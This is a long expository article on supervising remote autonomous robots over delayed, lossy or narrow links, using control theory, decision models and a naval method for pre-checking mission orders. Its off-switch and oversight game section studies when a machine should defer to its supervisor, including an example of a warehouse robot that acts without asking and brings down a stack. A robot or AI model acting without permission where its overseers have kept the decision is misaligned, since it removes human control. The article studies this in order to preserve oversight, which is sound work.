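# Human supervision of autonomous robots under unreliable communication links

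## How links fail, and what a supervisor loses

A human supervisor gives an autonomous robot tasks, monitors it and can step in, while the robot handles its own moment-to-moment driving, flying or swimming. If the robot is far away, the supervisor depends entirely on a communication link to send commands and receive pictures and status reports. Mars rovers, undersea vehicles, rescue robots in collapsed buildings, driverless cars and military drones all use links that are sometimes slow, low-bandwidth or down, which limits what the supervisor can see and control.

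Engineers usually prepare for an unreliable link by checking the robot's instructions before it leaves and by building in limits that hold when nobody can intervene. How much either measure helps depends on how the link has failed, and links can fail in several quite different ways.

### Delay, outage and narrow links

Delay is the time a message takes to arrive. Over long distances, most of it is the signal's travel time, and it hardly changes from one minute to the next. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA. Radio waves take 12.5 minutes to cover that distance, so the round-trip delay is 25 minutes. Over shorter distances, travel time can be a small part of the delay. The Moon is 1.3 light-seconds away, but a NASA planning presentation listed a delay of 10 seconds each way for Resource Prospector, a lunar rover that the agency later cancelled. In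 *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) steered a car over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. Video took an average of 202 milliseconds to get from the camera to the driver's screen (give or take 50, since the team read the times off filmed clocks), while a command and its reply together took only 47 milliseconds. Most of the video delay came from capturing, compressing and displaying the images, so a faster network would do little to reduce it.

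A delay that varies is worse than a steady one of similar size. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, cite earlier research in which people steering vehicles remotely coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. This is plausible, because a driver can learn to turn the wheel a fifth of a second early only if the delay stays the same. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, streamed video from a car over live 5G in Minneapolis and saw the delay jump from 0.1 to 4 seconds when the network slowed, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. A car at 30 km/h covers 33 metres in 4 seconds. Varying delay also makes it hard to tell whether a message is lost or just late. If messages always take two seconds, one that has not arrived after three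 is lost, but if they take anywhere from 0.1 to 4 seconds, it may still be on its way.

In an outage, no messages get through. Many outages are foreseeable. A rover on Mars loses sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day as the planet turns, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026), and the gap is far longer when Mars passes behind the Sun. Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* quotes the Curiosity rover's team, who could not safely send commands for three weeks during one such period. The rover worked through a long plan that the team had uploaded beforehand. But if something fails unexpectedly during a foreseen outage, controllers may not find out until contact was due to resume. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars in December 2025 for what should have been less than an hour, and controllers never heard from it again, as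 Ars Technica's *After 11 years at Mars, NASA's MAVEN spacecraft went out* (2026) recounts. They sent commands for a while without knowing whether the orbiter received them, and gave up the following June.

Short outages matter too, if the robot is fast. A drone on a mobile network keeps switching from one cell to the next, a step that engineers call a handover. Melo, Kadota and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?*, analysed 547 recordings from commercial 5G networks. At a height of 300 metres, an outage followed 16.9% of the handovers that the network had logged as successful, with a median length of about 2.2 seconds. At 14.6 handovers per kilometre, that works out at two or three outages in every kilometre of flight. The paper also gives a simple formula for what silence costs:

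r = r_min + v_max × Δ

Here r is the radius of the circle in which the drone might be, r_min the ordinary error in its position, v_max its top speed and Δ the age of its last message. For a drone limited to 14 metres a second, 2.2 seconds of silence add 31 metres to the radius. (The drone may know perfectly well where it is. The circle describes what everyone else knows.)

A low-bandwidth link works but carries few bits per second. Underwater links are the extreme case. Radio signals travel only a few metres through water, as *System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (2022) explains, and light travels tens of metres at best. Beyond about 100 metres, sound is the only wireless option, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), and long-range sound links carry tens to hundreds of bits per second. Shorter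 links are faster. The robot in *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2019) had a peak rate of about 10 kilobits per second over one kilometre. Sound also travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, according to *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018), so the supervisor of an undersea robot faces a long delay as well as low bandwidth.

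Bandwidth falls with distance underground. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) compares three radios carried by one entry in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground robots run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Wi-Fi ran at 50 megabits per second, the mid-range radio at 1 megabit and the long-range module at 432 bits. At full speed, a one-megabyte photograph takes a sixth of a second over the Wi-Fi, 8 seconds over the mid-range radio and about five hours over the long-range module. Relays are only a partial solution. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that a rival team's early relay chain lost half its bandwidth at every hop. The team gave up on covering the whole area and built robots that work out of range and come back to report.

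Low bandwidth can also cause delay. When a camera produces frames faster than the link can carry them, each new frame waits behind those already queued. Fezeu and colleagues observed this lag growing during the drive, and 29.2% of uncompressed frames took more than 100 milliseconds, their limit for safe steering. Compression cut the share of late frames to about half a percent but reduced picture quality.

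| Setting | Main cause | Delay, one way | Bandwidth and outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Distance, ground systems | 1.3 s for the radio signal alone; 10 s in the plan for Resource Prospector | 236 kbit/s from the rover's mission to Earth |
| Mars | Distance, the planet's rotation, the Sun | 12.5 min on average | Up to 2 Mbit/s from rover to orbiter; Earth out of sight about 12 hours a day; about three weeks without commands behind the Sun |
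| Underwater sound | Slow waves, echoes, noise | About 0.7 s per km | About 10 kbit/s over 1 km; tens to hundreds of bit/s at long range |
| Tunnels and rubble | Rock, bends, reinforced concrete | Short while a link exists | 50 Mbit/s close by, 1 Mbit/s at mid range, 432 bit/s at long range; outages of minutes or more |
| Mobile networks | Handovers, crowded cells, buildings | About 0.02 s for commands; 0.05 to 0.2 s for video, with spikes to 4 s | Outages of about 2 s after some handovers |
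| Jammed radio | Another transmitter drowns the signal | No useful figure, since nothing may arrive | Outage for as long as the jamming lasts |

False or altered messages are a separate danger because the link can appear to work normally throughout. Radio noise can flip bits in a command. An attacker can forge an order, change a position report, or record a genuine order and resend it later. Engineers counter this with an authentication code, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and with a counter that exposes old messages. The robot discards any message that fails these checks. The checks are well worth having, but the robot must still cope with the loss of the messages it discards.

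### Instructing, approving, watching and stopping

A supervisor has four jobs, and the faults do not hurt them equally.

Of the supervisor's tasks, instructing tolerates a poor link best, because commands are short. A 50-byte command takes about a second even over the 432-bit module, and the underground team eventually used that module to call back robots that had strayed beyond the range of the better radios. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili, 2019) describes a system that needs even less communication. The supervisor sends only high-level commands, and both ends stay silent as long as each can predict what the other is doing. A delayed instruction is still useful if it makes sense when it arrives.

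Approving means permitting a particular action, such as a drive across a slope or the use of a weapon. If a supervisor does this well in advance, even a steady delay of 12.5 minutes only makes the process take longer. Approval on the spot is harder because the robot has to request it and wait a full round trip for the answer. A parked rover can wait that long, but an aircraft on approach often cannot. In both cases the supervisor relies on the last picture to arrive, and the longer the delay or outage, the older that picture is when the robot acts.

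When bandwidth runs short, a supervisor's ability to watch the robot suffers first. Mobile networks make this worse because their designers expected people to download far more than they upload. On one network, Fezeu and colleagues measured an average of 527 megabits per second to the vehicle and 78 megabits per second from it. A single laser scanner of the kind used in driverless cars produces 277 megabits per second. Commands on that network had a median delay of only 17 milliseconds, so a supervisor may be able to send them quickly while seeing only part of what the vehicle's sensors record.

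The Perseverance rover was in a similar position in late 2026. Its main relay radio failed on 30 October, Jspace News reports, and the backup transmitted at about half its proper power, so engineers set both aside and used the slow direct link to Earth. They could still command the rover and check its condition, but they paused its cameras and instruments to keep the link free for diagnostic data. The rover had resumed its scientific work by 8 December (NASA, 2026).

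Stopping needs hardly any bandwidth, but it is the job that delay destroys. Suppose the supervisor sees a hazard and sends a stop command. Before the robot even begins to brake, it has travelled

distance = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay)

For the Luxembourg car at 30 km/h, with one second for the driver to react, this distance is about 10 metres, mostly because of the driver's reaction time, though Testouri and colleagues judged their system safe only below 20 km/h. An undersea vehicle 5 kilometres away, moving at 1.5 metres per second, covers 10 metres during the signal's round trip alone. A Mars rover moving at 4 centimetres per second, about its top speed, covers 60 metres in a round trip. With a long, steady delay, a supervisor can still approve or cancel plans in advance, such as tomorrow's drive, but a remote stop is useless against anything that happens faster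 than the round trip, such as the rover driving into a hole just ahead.

During an outage, the supervisor cannot stop the robot remotely. The only substitute is a robot that stops itself when it receives no signal, but then the supervisor no longer controls the stop. False messages threaten all four of the supervisor's jobs. A forged picture misleads a supervisor who is watching the robot or approving its actions, and a forged command lets someone else control the robot.

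### From steering to autonomy

How many of these jobs need a live link depends on how the work is divided between the person and the robot. In teleoperation, a person at a distance steers continuously, so watching and instructing never stop, and any fault shows at once. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes at times, while the robot closes its own control loops, measuring and correcting its movements without the person's input. With autonomy, the robot does even more of the work. NASA defines autonomy as the ability of a system "to achieve goals while operating independently of external control".

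Human control of a robot ranges from teleoperation to occasional supervision, and one machine can move along that scale in an afternoon. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two ways for a person to help a driverless car that is stuck. The person can take over the wheel and brakes, which is extremely sensitive to link quality, or give a high-level command, such as telling the car to continue because the obstacle has gone, which is less sensitive. NASA's rule of thumb is that a robot needs autonomy when decisions must be made faster than delay, bandwidth and contact times allow. Accordingly, NASA planned for Resource Prospector, a lunar rover with a communication delay of 10 seconds, to rely on human drivers more than the Mars rovers do. The claim, common in naval robotics, that people can supervise robots without constant contact applies to the part of the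 scale beyond teleoperation.

### The two remedies, and what happens in the silence

Take a drone that photographs a quarry for a survey company and loses its radio link halfway through.

Before take-off, the pilot and the planning software checked that every leg of the flight plan lies inside the quarry, that the height clears the crane, and that the battery will last with some to spare. These are pre-validated instructions, meaning orders that someone has checked for correctness and permissibility before the robot acts on them. The drone also stores the quarry's boundary, and its flight computer prevents it from crossing that line whatever command it receives. This is an onboard constraint, a limit that the robot enforces itself without needing a link.

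The check and the boundary catch different mistakes. If someone swaps two digits and the plan leads over the school next door, the check should catch the error, and if it doesn't, the boundary will. If the plan covers the wrong half of the quarry, only the check can help, since both halves are inside the boundary. A forged command that arrives in mid-flight never went through the check, which leaves the boundary as the only protection. Neither helps if a second crane goes up inside the boundary after the pilot has checked the plan. To avoid the crane, the drone would need a further constraint, such as a minimum distance from anything its sensors detect.

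With either remedy, the drone still needs a fallback behaviour for when the link is lost, which may be to stop, wait, return, land or carry on. This drone climbs to 50 metres after ten seconds without contact, flies home in a straight line and lands. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes underground robots that retrace their path until they regain contact, but only after more than ten minutes out of range. A fallback is an order given before departure, and it can be wrong like any other. The straight line home may run through the crane. Someone with a jammer can also choose when the drone turns back. No single fallback is safe for every machine, since a rover can stand still for three weeks, a small hovering drone has perhaps twenty minutes of battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

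## What theory says about late and missing commands

Control theory, the mathematics of steering things by feedback, gives limits on how delayed or intermittent a link can be before a supervisor's corrections stop helping. The models behind these limits are far simpler than any real robot. They are useful mainly for identifying the property of a link that causes the problem, which isn't always the obvious one.

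### Steering through a delay

Suppose a supervisor on Earth continuously steers a rover on the Moon, trying to keep it on a straight line. Let x be the rover's sideways distance from the line. The supervisor follows the simplest sensible rule, which is to steer back faster the further off the rover looks. With no delay the rover's sideways speed would be −kx, where k is the strength of the correction, and the error would die away smoothly however large k was. With a delay, the supervisor reacts to an old picture and the rover obeys an old command, so

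dx/dt = −k·x(t−T)

where T is the round-trip delay. A k of 0.5 per second means that the supervisor steers back at half a metre per second when the rover appears to be one metre off.

The error dies away only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, the rover weaves from side to side in swings of constant size, which can be written as x = cos(ωt). Its sideways speed is then −ω·sin(ωt), which by the equation must also equal −k·cos(ωt−ωT). The two expressions first match when ωT = π/2, which turns the delayed cosine into a sine, and ω = k, so kT = π/2. The delay is then a quarter of a full weave, so the hardest push, which the supervisor ordered when the rover was furthest out, takes effect just as the rover crosses the line and carries it equally far out on the other side. With a stronger push or a longer delay, each swing is wider than the last. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability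 and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the same limit by elementary means and also finds that the rover returns fastest without weaving when kT = 1/e, or about 0.37.

At the Moon's round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds, k must stay under about 0.6 per second. The fastest smooth return needs a k of only 0.14, or 14 centimetres per second for each metre of error. These figures account only for the signal's travel time. If the supervisor takes a second to react, the upper limit on k drops to 0.44. At the 10 seconds each way in the plan for Resource Prospector, it drops to 0.08. On Mars it would be about a millimetre per second for each metre of error, which is too slow to correct for anything sudden.

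When the delay varies, the limit on kT falls from π/2 to 3/2. Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk, in *A Global Stability Criterion for Scalar Functional Differential Equations*, credit this result to the mathematician Myshkis and quote it as the best possible. The drop from 1.57 to 1.5 matters much less than the change in T, which now stands for the longest delay that can occur. On the Minneapolis 5G network, where the video delay jumped between 0.1 and 4 seconds, a steady delay of 0.1 seconds would permit a k of nearly 16, but the 4-second spikes lower the guaranteed limit to about 0.4. To be safe on such a link, a supervisor has to steer as if the delay were always at its longest.

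In this model, all the instability comes from the corrections. If the supervisor did nothing, the rover would stay a metre off its line. Operators tend to discover for themselves that they can avoid the instability by making a short move and then waiting for the picture to show the result. Alternatively, the rover can hold the line using its own sensors, with a delay of milliseconds, while the supervisor only chooses the line. The stability limit is therefore a good argument for supervisory control. It is much less useful for deciding whether anyone should check the line beforehand, or which limits the rover should enforce.

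### When messages go missing

Some machines are unstable unless something keeps correcting them. A helicopter with its stabiliser switched off, for example, tips faster the further it has tipped, so tracking it requires fresh measurements. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) works out how many measurements can be lost before the tracking fails.

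In the simplest version, a single number describes the machine's state. Each time step multiplies any error in the estimate by a factor a, greater than 1, and adds some random noise. A sensor report arrives with a fixed probability at each step. The tracker combines its own prediction with whatever arrives, using a Kalman filter, the standard method for this. When a report gets through, the estimate snaps back to roughly the accuracy of the sensor. When it doesn't, the squared error grows by a². The average squared error therefore grows by at least

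(1 − arrival probability) × a²

from one step to the next, apart from the noise, and it stays bounded only if this product is below 1. In other words, messages must arrive with a probability above 1 − 1/a². For a = 1.2 the threshold is 0.31, and for a = 2 it is 0.75. The change is abrupt. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = 1.25, whose threshold is 0.36, and raising the arrival probability from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the error about a thousandfold.

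The result that a link can lose two messages in three and still do its job assumes that the system is linear, that the tracker knows how it behaves, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that each report arrives either on time or never. When the system has several interacting quantities, the formula generally gives only a lower bound on the threshold. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, computed the exact threshold for a much wider class of systems. The most important assumption is that losses are independent, like coin tosses.

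On real links they come in clumps. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, treat a link that switches between working and broken, with one probability of failing and another of recovering at each step. For a system as simple as the one above, the condition becomes

a²(1 − s) < 1

where s is the chance that a broken link recovers at the next step. How often the link fails has dropped out altogether. For a = 1.2, outages must last less than about 3.3 steps on average. Suppose a link works 99% of the time but its outages last ten steps on average, so that s = 0.1. Then a²(1 − s) is 1.3 and the average squared error grows without limit, though 99 reports in 100 arrive. If an engineer knew only the percentage of messages delivered, this link would look excellent.

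The average error can grow without bound even though, in any single run, the link eventually recovers and the error shrinks again. This happens because very long outages, though rare, produce errors large enough to outweigh everything else. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical probability depends on how error is measured. If we use the plain size of the error instead of its square, the threshold for a = 1.2 is 1 − 1/a, or 0.17. So 0.31 doesn't separate safe robots from unsafe ones. A robot next to a cliff can do badly even when the probability is far above 0.31, because one large error is enough to send it over.

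Controlling the machine is subject to the same limit as tracking it. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Time Varying Optimal Control with Packet Losses*, proved that no controller can stabilise the system below the threshold. They also count data that arrives too late to use as lost. *Foundations of control and estimation over lossy networks* (Schenato, 2007) covers lost commands as well as lost reports. If the receiver acknowledges each command, there is again a critical reliability. Without acknowledgements, the controller has no confirmation of which commands took effect, and engineers can no longer design the estimator and the controller separately. An acknowledgement needs only a few bits, so it is usually worth sending even over a low-bandwidth link.

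(A late command can be worse than a lost one if the robot obeys it. In a case study of a drone following a target, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics*, more than doubled the drone's safety rate by having it carry out command packets selectively.)

Balancing a drone from the ground at ten steps a second, with a = 1.2, would require outages to average less than a third of a second. The outages that Melo and colleagues found after handovers had a median of 2.2 seconds. But drones balance themselves, which lowers a to 1 or below and the threshold to zero. During an outage, the supervisor's uncertainty about a drone's position then grows no faster than the drone can fly, and almost any link that recovers now and then will keep that uncertainty bounded. The theorem is thus a very strong argument for putting the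 fast loops on board, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do with its tasks while nobody is in touch.

### Act or wait

Suppose a robot reaches the next step of its instructions during an outage and can either go ahead or wait for the link to return. The following model illustrates this choice with invented numbers.

- p is the chance that the standing instruction is wrong in this situation.
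- L is the harm if the robot carries out a wrong instruction.
- W is the cost of waiting for the link.
- q is the share of wrong cases that an onboard check catches.
- f is the share of perfectly good cases in which the check stops the robot anyway.

Acting costs pL on average and waiting costs W. If the robot acts under the check and waits whenever the check stops it, the average cost is

p(1−q)L + [pq + (1−p)f]W

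The first term is the harm from errors the check misses. The second is the loss from all the stops, justified or not. The three cases below use p = 0.02, q = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Case | L | W | Act | Wait | Act under the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm, short wait | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 | **2.67** |
| Severe harm, short wait | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | **10** | 20.67 |
| Moderate harm, long wait | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 | **8.70** |

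With p, q and f fixed, the best choice depends only on the ratio of the harm, L, to the loss from waiting, W. Below a ratio of about 4, the robot should act without the check, because the false stops would lose more than the check saves. Between about 4 and 470, it should act under the check, and above that it should wait. Without a check, it should wait once the ratio reaches 50, so a decent check raises the limit for acting by a factor of about nine.

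A worse link usually means longer waits, which raises W and favours going ahead under a check. It doesn't change L, so a bad link alone can't determine whether the robot should wait. If a mistake would kill someone and waiting would use an hour of battery, the robot should wait, however bad the link is.

Checking the instructions before departure lowers p, and better onboard constraints raise q. In the severe case, acting under the check would become better than waiting if p fell below about 0.9% or q rose above about 95%. Either improvement would be enough by itself, which helps if one is much easier to make than the other.

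In practice, p and q are seldom known. An engineer can estimate q by testing the check against faults, but only faults that someone has thought of, and p depends on situations that nobody foresaw when writing the instruction. This hardly matters in the first case, where waiting would be better only if p were above about 9% or q below about 53%. The severe case is much closer to the break-even point, so the model's answer there looks precise but depends on guesses about p and q.

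p may also be higher during an outage than on average over the mission. A roof fall in a tunnel can cut the radio link and block the planned route at the same time, and a jammer may be active because the situation has changed. The model also assumes that waiting is safe and that the supervisor makes no mistakes. But a robot waiting in a burning building may be destroyed before the link returns, and a supervisor may approve the wrong action.

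Averages also hide the risk of errors that many robots share. Suppose a hundred robots each have a 2% chance of a wrong instruction. If the errors are independent, two robots will go wrong on average. If all hundred run the same instruction, there is a 98% chance that none goes wrong and a 2% chance that all do. The average number of failures is the same, but an organisation that can absorb two accidents may not survive a hundred. A check doesn't help much if every robot's copy has the same gap. It would be safer to send one robot ahead and hold the rest until it reports back, provided the link is good enough.

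### When a machine should ask

In the systems discussed so far, an engineer decides whether the robot waits. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses game theory to study a robot that decides for itself and has exactly the same goal as its supervisor. The robot can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait for the supervisor to allow or forbid the action. The supervisor knows whether the action is good, but the robot is unsure. Waiting is then never worse than acting, because a rational supervisor will block the action only when it is bad.

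The argument assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and a poor link undermines that assumption. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. In the paper's example, a software assistant is about to run code to delete files. The assistant can see whether the code is old or new, and only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

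| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from the question. The person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code loses on average, and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person's answers stay the same, but old code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play. A machine with exactly the right goals and a perfectly rational supervisor should therefore sometimes act without permission.

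They also prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person's observations already include everything useful in the machine's. If the machine's observations include everything useful in the person's, it never needs to defer. The machine can also always defer if it can transmit everything it observes, because the person then knows at least as much as it does. If the person can transmit everything they observe instead, the machine can decide alone.

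Between these extremes, deference doesn't rise steadily as the link from the machine widens. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the machine may face any of three situations, one common and two rare. If it can't send any information, it always asks. With two possible messages, it tells the person which of the two rare situations it is in, and acts alone in the common one. With three, it can report every situation and return to always asking. The rare situations can be arbitrarily rare, so a slightly better link can take the machine from always asking to hardly ever asking. The average payoff still rises, from 7.5 to 9.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the best payoff the pair can achieve.

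These results prove that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how common they are in practice. They also assume a single decision, shared goals, a rational person and a robot that loses nothing by asking. The last assumption fits a bad link worst, because a robot in an outage loses W by waiting for an answer and may not get one at all. That loss gives the robot a further reason to act alone, so the model probably overstates how often a distant robot with the right goals would defer.

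*The Oversight Game* (2025) does include a penalty for asking, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines that penalty with private knowledge on both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. The penalty for asking is 100. The robot predicts that the operator would approve anyway, so it pulls the item without asking and will probably bring the stack down.

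The robot and operator can avoid the accident if both understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong. The operator will then treat the request as a warning and stop the robot. In this example, asking is worthwhile as long as the robot estimates a more than 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would want to stop a hazardous grab. A bare request fits through almost any narrow link, even one that would take hours to send a photograph of the bracket. Requests must be rare, though, because a robot that asks at every step gives no warning when it asks about the shelf.

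All of these results concern machines that maximise a payoff, and as Garber and colleagues note, a payoff function may leave out things that people care about. A supervisor might want to keep certain decisions, such as the use of force, even if the robot is better informed and would choose well on average. Sharing goals with the robot won't guarantee that the supervisor keeps those decisions. The designer has to forbid the robot from acting on them without permission, even when the link is down.

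## Checking orders before the robot leaves

If a designer forbids a robot to act without permission, the prohibition has to be in a form that the robot can follow and a person can check. A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on such orders since the 1990s, mostly for undersea vehicles. Its main members are Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) write, "Autonomous systems can be ethically supervised by humans without constant communications."

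The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes a method of writing orders that people and machines can both read, attaching constraints (no-go areas, time limits, actions that need permission), and checking the orders and constraints together before the robot leaves. According to the paper, commanders can then be confident that a distant robot will follow their orders and won't do what they forbade. If that is right, a bad link matters much less than it seems to.

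### The distant commander

Navies managed for centuries without constant contact. A commander sends a ship away with orders and remains responsible for what it does, even if no word comes back for days. This is reasonable only if the crew is qualified for the task, has understood and acknowledged the orders, and can tell whether the task is going well. The group argues that a person who sends out a robot can take responsibility on the same terms, provided that the orders meet three requirements:

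- **Semantic correctness.** The operator understands the whole mission, including which task follows which in all foreseeable circumstances.
- **Consistent clarity.** The robot works from the same orders that the operator approved, and no translation step in between can change their meaning.
- **Executable composition.** The orders contain only tasks that people trust this robot to perform and constraints that it can monitor.

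*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020), a set of slides for a naval working group, suggests testing orders by checking whether an officer can read them and say that their own team could carry them out. If the officer can't follow the orders, they probably need more work anyway.

Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) also propose, in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, that the senior specialist who approves the orders could be the only person legally accountable for any errors in them. That would be a heavy responsibility for one person, so it matters what the checks cover.

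### From orders to a graph

The group's standard example is an undersea vehicle that searches two areas, takes a sample, meets another vehicle and goes home. A human crew could work from a list of these five tasks and use its judgement if one went wrong, but a robot needs instructions in advance for what to do after each failure. The planner therefore turns the list into a graph of goals.

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
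|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery point | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

In later versions, a goal can also end in a third way, when the robot is about to break a constraint. Typical constraints for this mission would be to stay 1,000 metres away from any surface vessel and to keep the error in the robot's position within a set limit. Brutzman and colleagues use the same outcome when a task runs out of time or the robot can't tell whether it has succeeded. A separate branch for this outcome is useful because a robot that finds nothing in area A may as well try area B, but one that no longer knows where it is should probably do something else.

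The planner writes the graph in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a mission language that labels every item so that software can read it. A program first checks the syntax by comparing the orders with a template. It rejects orders with missing items, misplaced items or impossible numbers, such as a latitude of 95 degrees.

The next check is logical. It uses an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate to each other. A mission must start with exactly one goal, for instance. Each goal can have at most one successor for each outcome, every goal must be reachable from the first, and no goal may lead back to itself. The vehicle must be capable of every goal and able to detect every constraint. A program called a reasoner applies these rules and reports any contradiction. (It can't do quite all of this alone. The standard ontology language struggles with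 rules about "every constraint" and with the ban on loops, so ordinary software has to help.)

Finally, the planner runs the mission in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves through the water, and watches what it does.

### Trying every branch

A person can first test the graph by taking the robot's role. In the 2012 version, a short program presents each goal, the person types in whether it succeeded, and the program moves to the next goal. Brutzman and colleagues worked through every possible set of answers for the five-goal mission.

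The mission can unfold in surprisingly few ways. Goals 3 and 4 need no question, since the mission continues in the same way whether they succeed or fail. That leaves three yes-or-no questions, which give six cases rather than eight because the question about the sample comes up only if the search of area A has succeeded. The group then added two ethical constraints. If the robot couldn't search area A ethically, it was to skip to goal 4, and if it couldn't carry out goal 3, 4 or 5 ethically, it was to abort. The program now had eight questions, which a person could answer in 256 ways, but most missions end long before the eighth question and only 19 sequences can occur. The three researchers read all 19 and agreed that each was what they had intended.

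This is what the group means by proving a mission correct, and it does prove the order of the goals correct if two conditions hold. One is that the graph must be small. A chain of eight goals, each with three outcomes that all lead to the next goal, has 6,561 routes, too many for anyone to read. A planner could check the 24 individual branches instead, but might then miss a route that doesn't make sense as a whole even though each step looks sensible.

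The other condition is that the graph has no loops, since a loop can make the number of cases infinite. Real missions have many loops, such as searching until the robot finds its target. The group puts each loop inside a single goal and gives it a time limit. If time runs out, the goal fails and the mission follows the branch the graph already has for that failure. This keeps the mission from getting stuck, but the proof doesn't cover what happens inside each goal. A search routine that works its way around obstacles, for example, may behave differently on every seabed, and nobody can test it on all of them.

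The group came to prefer simple graphs through experience with its first vehicle, Phoenix, which worked out its missions in the 1990s by logical inference from rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers realised that they had no general way to prove such a mission correct beforehand. For its successor, Aries, they used explicit branches, which let them check every outcome.

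### Four naval missions

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, contains the most developed version of the method. It applies the method to four missions of increasing difficulty and uses them to derive four levels at which a navy might qualify a robot, much as it qualifies sailors.

| Level | Mission | Force the robot may use | The supervisor's part |
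|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Lifesaving, close to the ship | Can order the robot away or steer it directly |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifeboat tracking | Lifesaving, beyond the horizon | Sets default behaviour for when the link fails |
| 3. Advanced | Pirates attacking a merchant ship | Lifesaving or lethal, over long periods | Confirms who the pirates are and orders any attack |
| 4. Operational standard | Hospital-ship decoy | Lifesaving or lethal, against an enemy who deceives | Confirms the identification and authorises any attack |

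In the first mission, the robot launches, goes to the sailor's last known position and follows the sailor until rescuers arrive. The ship is close by, so the crew can intervene at once. In the lifeboat mission, the robot works over the horizon, where the link may be intermittent, so the orders have to cover running low on fuel and perhaps a handover to a supervisor on another ship. In the pirate mission, the robot approaches, identifies the boats and gives warnings before any attack. The planner also has to decide beforehand whether a robot that is short of ammunition should keep fighting or hold back. This mission needs loops in its decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the top-level graph have none. Brutzman and colleagues use human checkpoints to keep the robot from getting stuck, and leave the exact conditions for ending each loop to future work.

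In the hospital-ship mission, an enemy arranges for a hospital ship to emit a warship's radio signals. The report compares two sets of orders. Under the first, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks immediately, which is a war crime. Under the second, the robots compare the signals with other information about the ship and need a person's permission to attack. They don't receive permission, so they report the threat and look for the real enemy.

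The comparison is a good argument for requiring permission but a much weaker one for the logical check, since both sets of orders could pass the basic rules about goals and successors. To reject the first set, the planner would need a further rule that every attack requires permission. The ontology can include such rules, and the 2020 report envisages queries that test orders against the rules of engagement, but someone has to think of each rule first.

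An enemy could replace correct orders on their way to the robot, so the report proposes to compress, sign and encrypt each message. An enemy who captures the robot and reads its memory could forge an authentication code based on a shared key, but not a digital signature, because the commander signs with a private key and the robot needs only the public key to check the signature. A signature also makes an order hard for the commander to disown. Signing can use little extra bandwidth, since a common modern signature is only 64 bytes long.

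A signature doesn't reveal that an earlier message is missing. Brutzman and colleagues note that losing even one message can invalidate everything the robot does afterwards if that message contained a permission. They suggest a shared, blockchain-based ledger that would reveal gaps. A ledger is sensible for investigating an incident later, but the robot can't consult anyone else's copy during an outage. Their report describes the combination of compression, signing and encryption as only partly demonstrated, and the ledger as future work.

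### What ran at sea and what didn't

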